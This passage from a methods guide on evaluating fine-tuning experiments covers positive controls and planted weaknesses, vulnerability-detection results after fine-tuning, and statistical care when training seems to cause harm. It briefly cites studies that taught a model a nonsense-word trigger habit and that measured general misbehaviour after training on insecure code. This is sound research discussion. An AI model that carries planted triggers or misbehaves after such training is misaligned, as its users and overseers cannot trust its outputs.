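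3. Run the whole test on the damaged model, from finding the pattern to comparing the arms, with the same numbers of runs, examples and items.
4. Only if the test finds and repairs the planted weakness, treat a null on trigonometry as evidence.

Published studies have tried parts of this. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) removed the training content for one goal at a time and checked whether its method flagged that goal more strongly than the others, which tests detection but not repair. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) taught a small Qwen model to answer one nonsense word with another. Removing the examples responsible for this habit and retraining lowered a score for it by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing equally many random examples did not change the score in any run. Those runs predate some of the study's quality checks, but a working control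 should produce this kind of contrast.

The planted weakness must not be too easy to find, as the risky financial advice in the OLMo 3 filtering study may have been. Damage from fine-tuning may also be easier to undo than a gap left by pretraining, since the original skill may still be there. A failed positive control is therefore more informative than a successful one. If the test can't repair even planted damage, its null result on trigonometry is no evidence against the error pattern being causal.

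### When training makes the model worse

A drop in performance, unlike a null result, shows that the training changed the model, so more of the same data is unlikely to help. The drop may be on the target slice or in other abilities, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three models on five vulnerability datasets each. The test used code from the Linux operating system, half of it vulnerable and half with the vulnerability patched, so guessing would score 50%. These are Llama 3.1 8B's results on the older part of the test, without a hint about what to look for:

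| Training dataset | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 48.9% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| LineVul | 0.3% | 89.8% | 45.1% |
| Devign | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

If the target slice had been "vulnerable code", training on VDISC would have looked like a gain of 59 points and training on PrimeVul like a loss of 30. In both cases the model had only changed how readily it calls code vulnerable. After training on Devign, the model rarely gave a usable answer.

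Llama also got worse at naming the broad family a vulnerability belongs to after training on each of the five datasets. The largest loss was 49 points, after training on Devign, which labels code only as vulnerable or safe. Zibaeirad and Vieira call this decline catastrophic forgetting. Since the same model had nearly stopped answering the detection questions, part of the loss may come from a change in the form of its answers rather than from lost knowledge.

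Qwen3-4B seemed to benefit, gaining 27 to 42 points, but mainly because it had given no definite answer to most questions before training. On the newer code, it gained about as much on types of vulnerability missing from the training labels as on types they covered, so the specificity contrast was close to zero. The gains did follow the labels in one result, where models trained on VDISC, which covers five types, got better at identifying those five and no others. However, the older test had only 15 samples of those types.

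Apparent harm needs the same statistical care as an apparent gain. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 253 successful investigations of security incidents. Scores hardly changed on the training incidents, but fell from 29.3% to 24.1% on one held-out incident and from 36.4% to 9.1% on another. The larger fall may reflect a difference of only three answers, since the percentages would fit a drop from four correct to one out of 11.

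Comparing only the trained arms can completely hide harm that training causes in both. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured how far training on insecure code makes models misbehave in general by subtracting the effect of training on secure code. Some models also behaved worse after training on secure code, and the subtraction removes that part of the damage. In a fine-tuning test, comparing each trained arm with the no-training arm avoids this problem.
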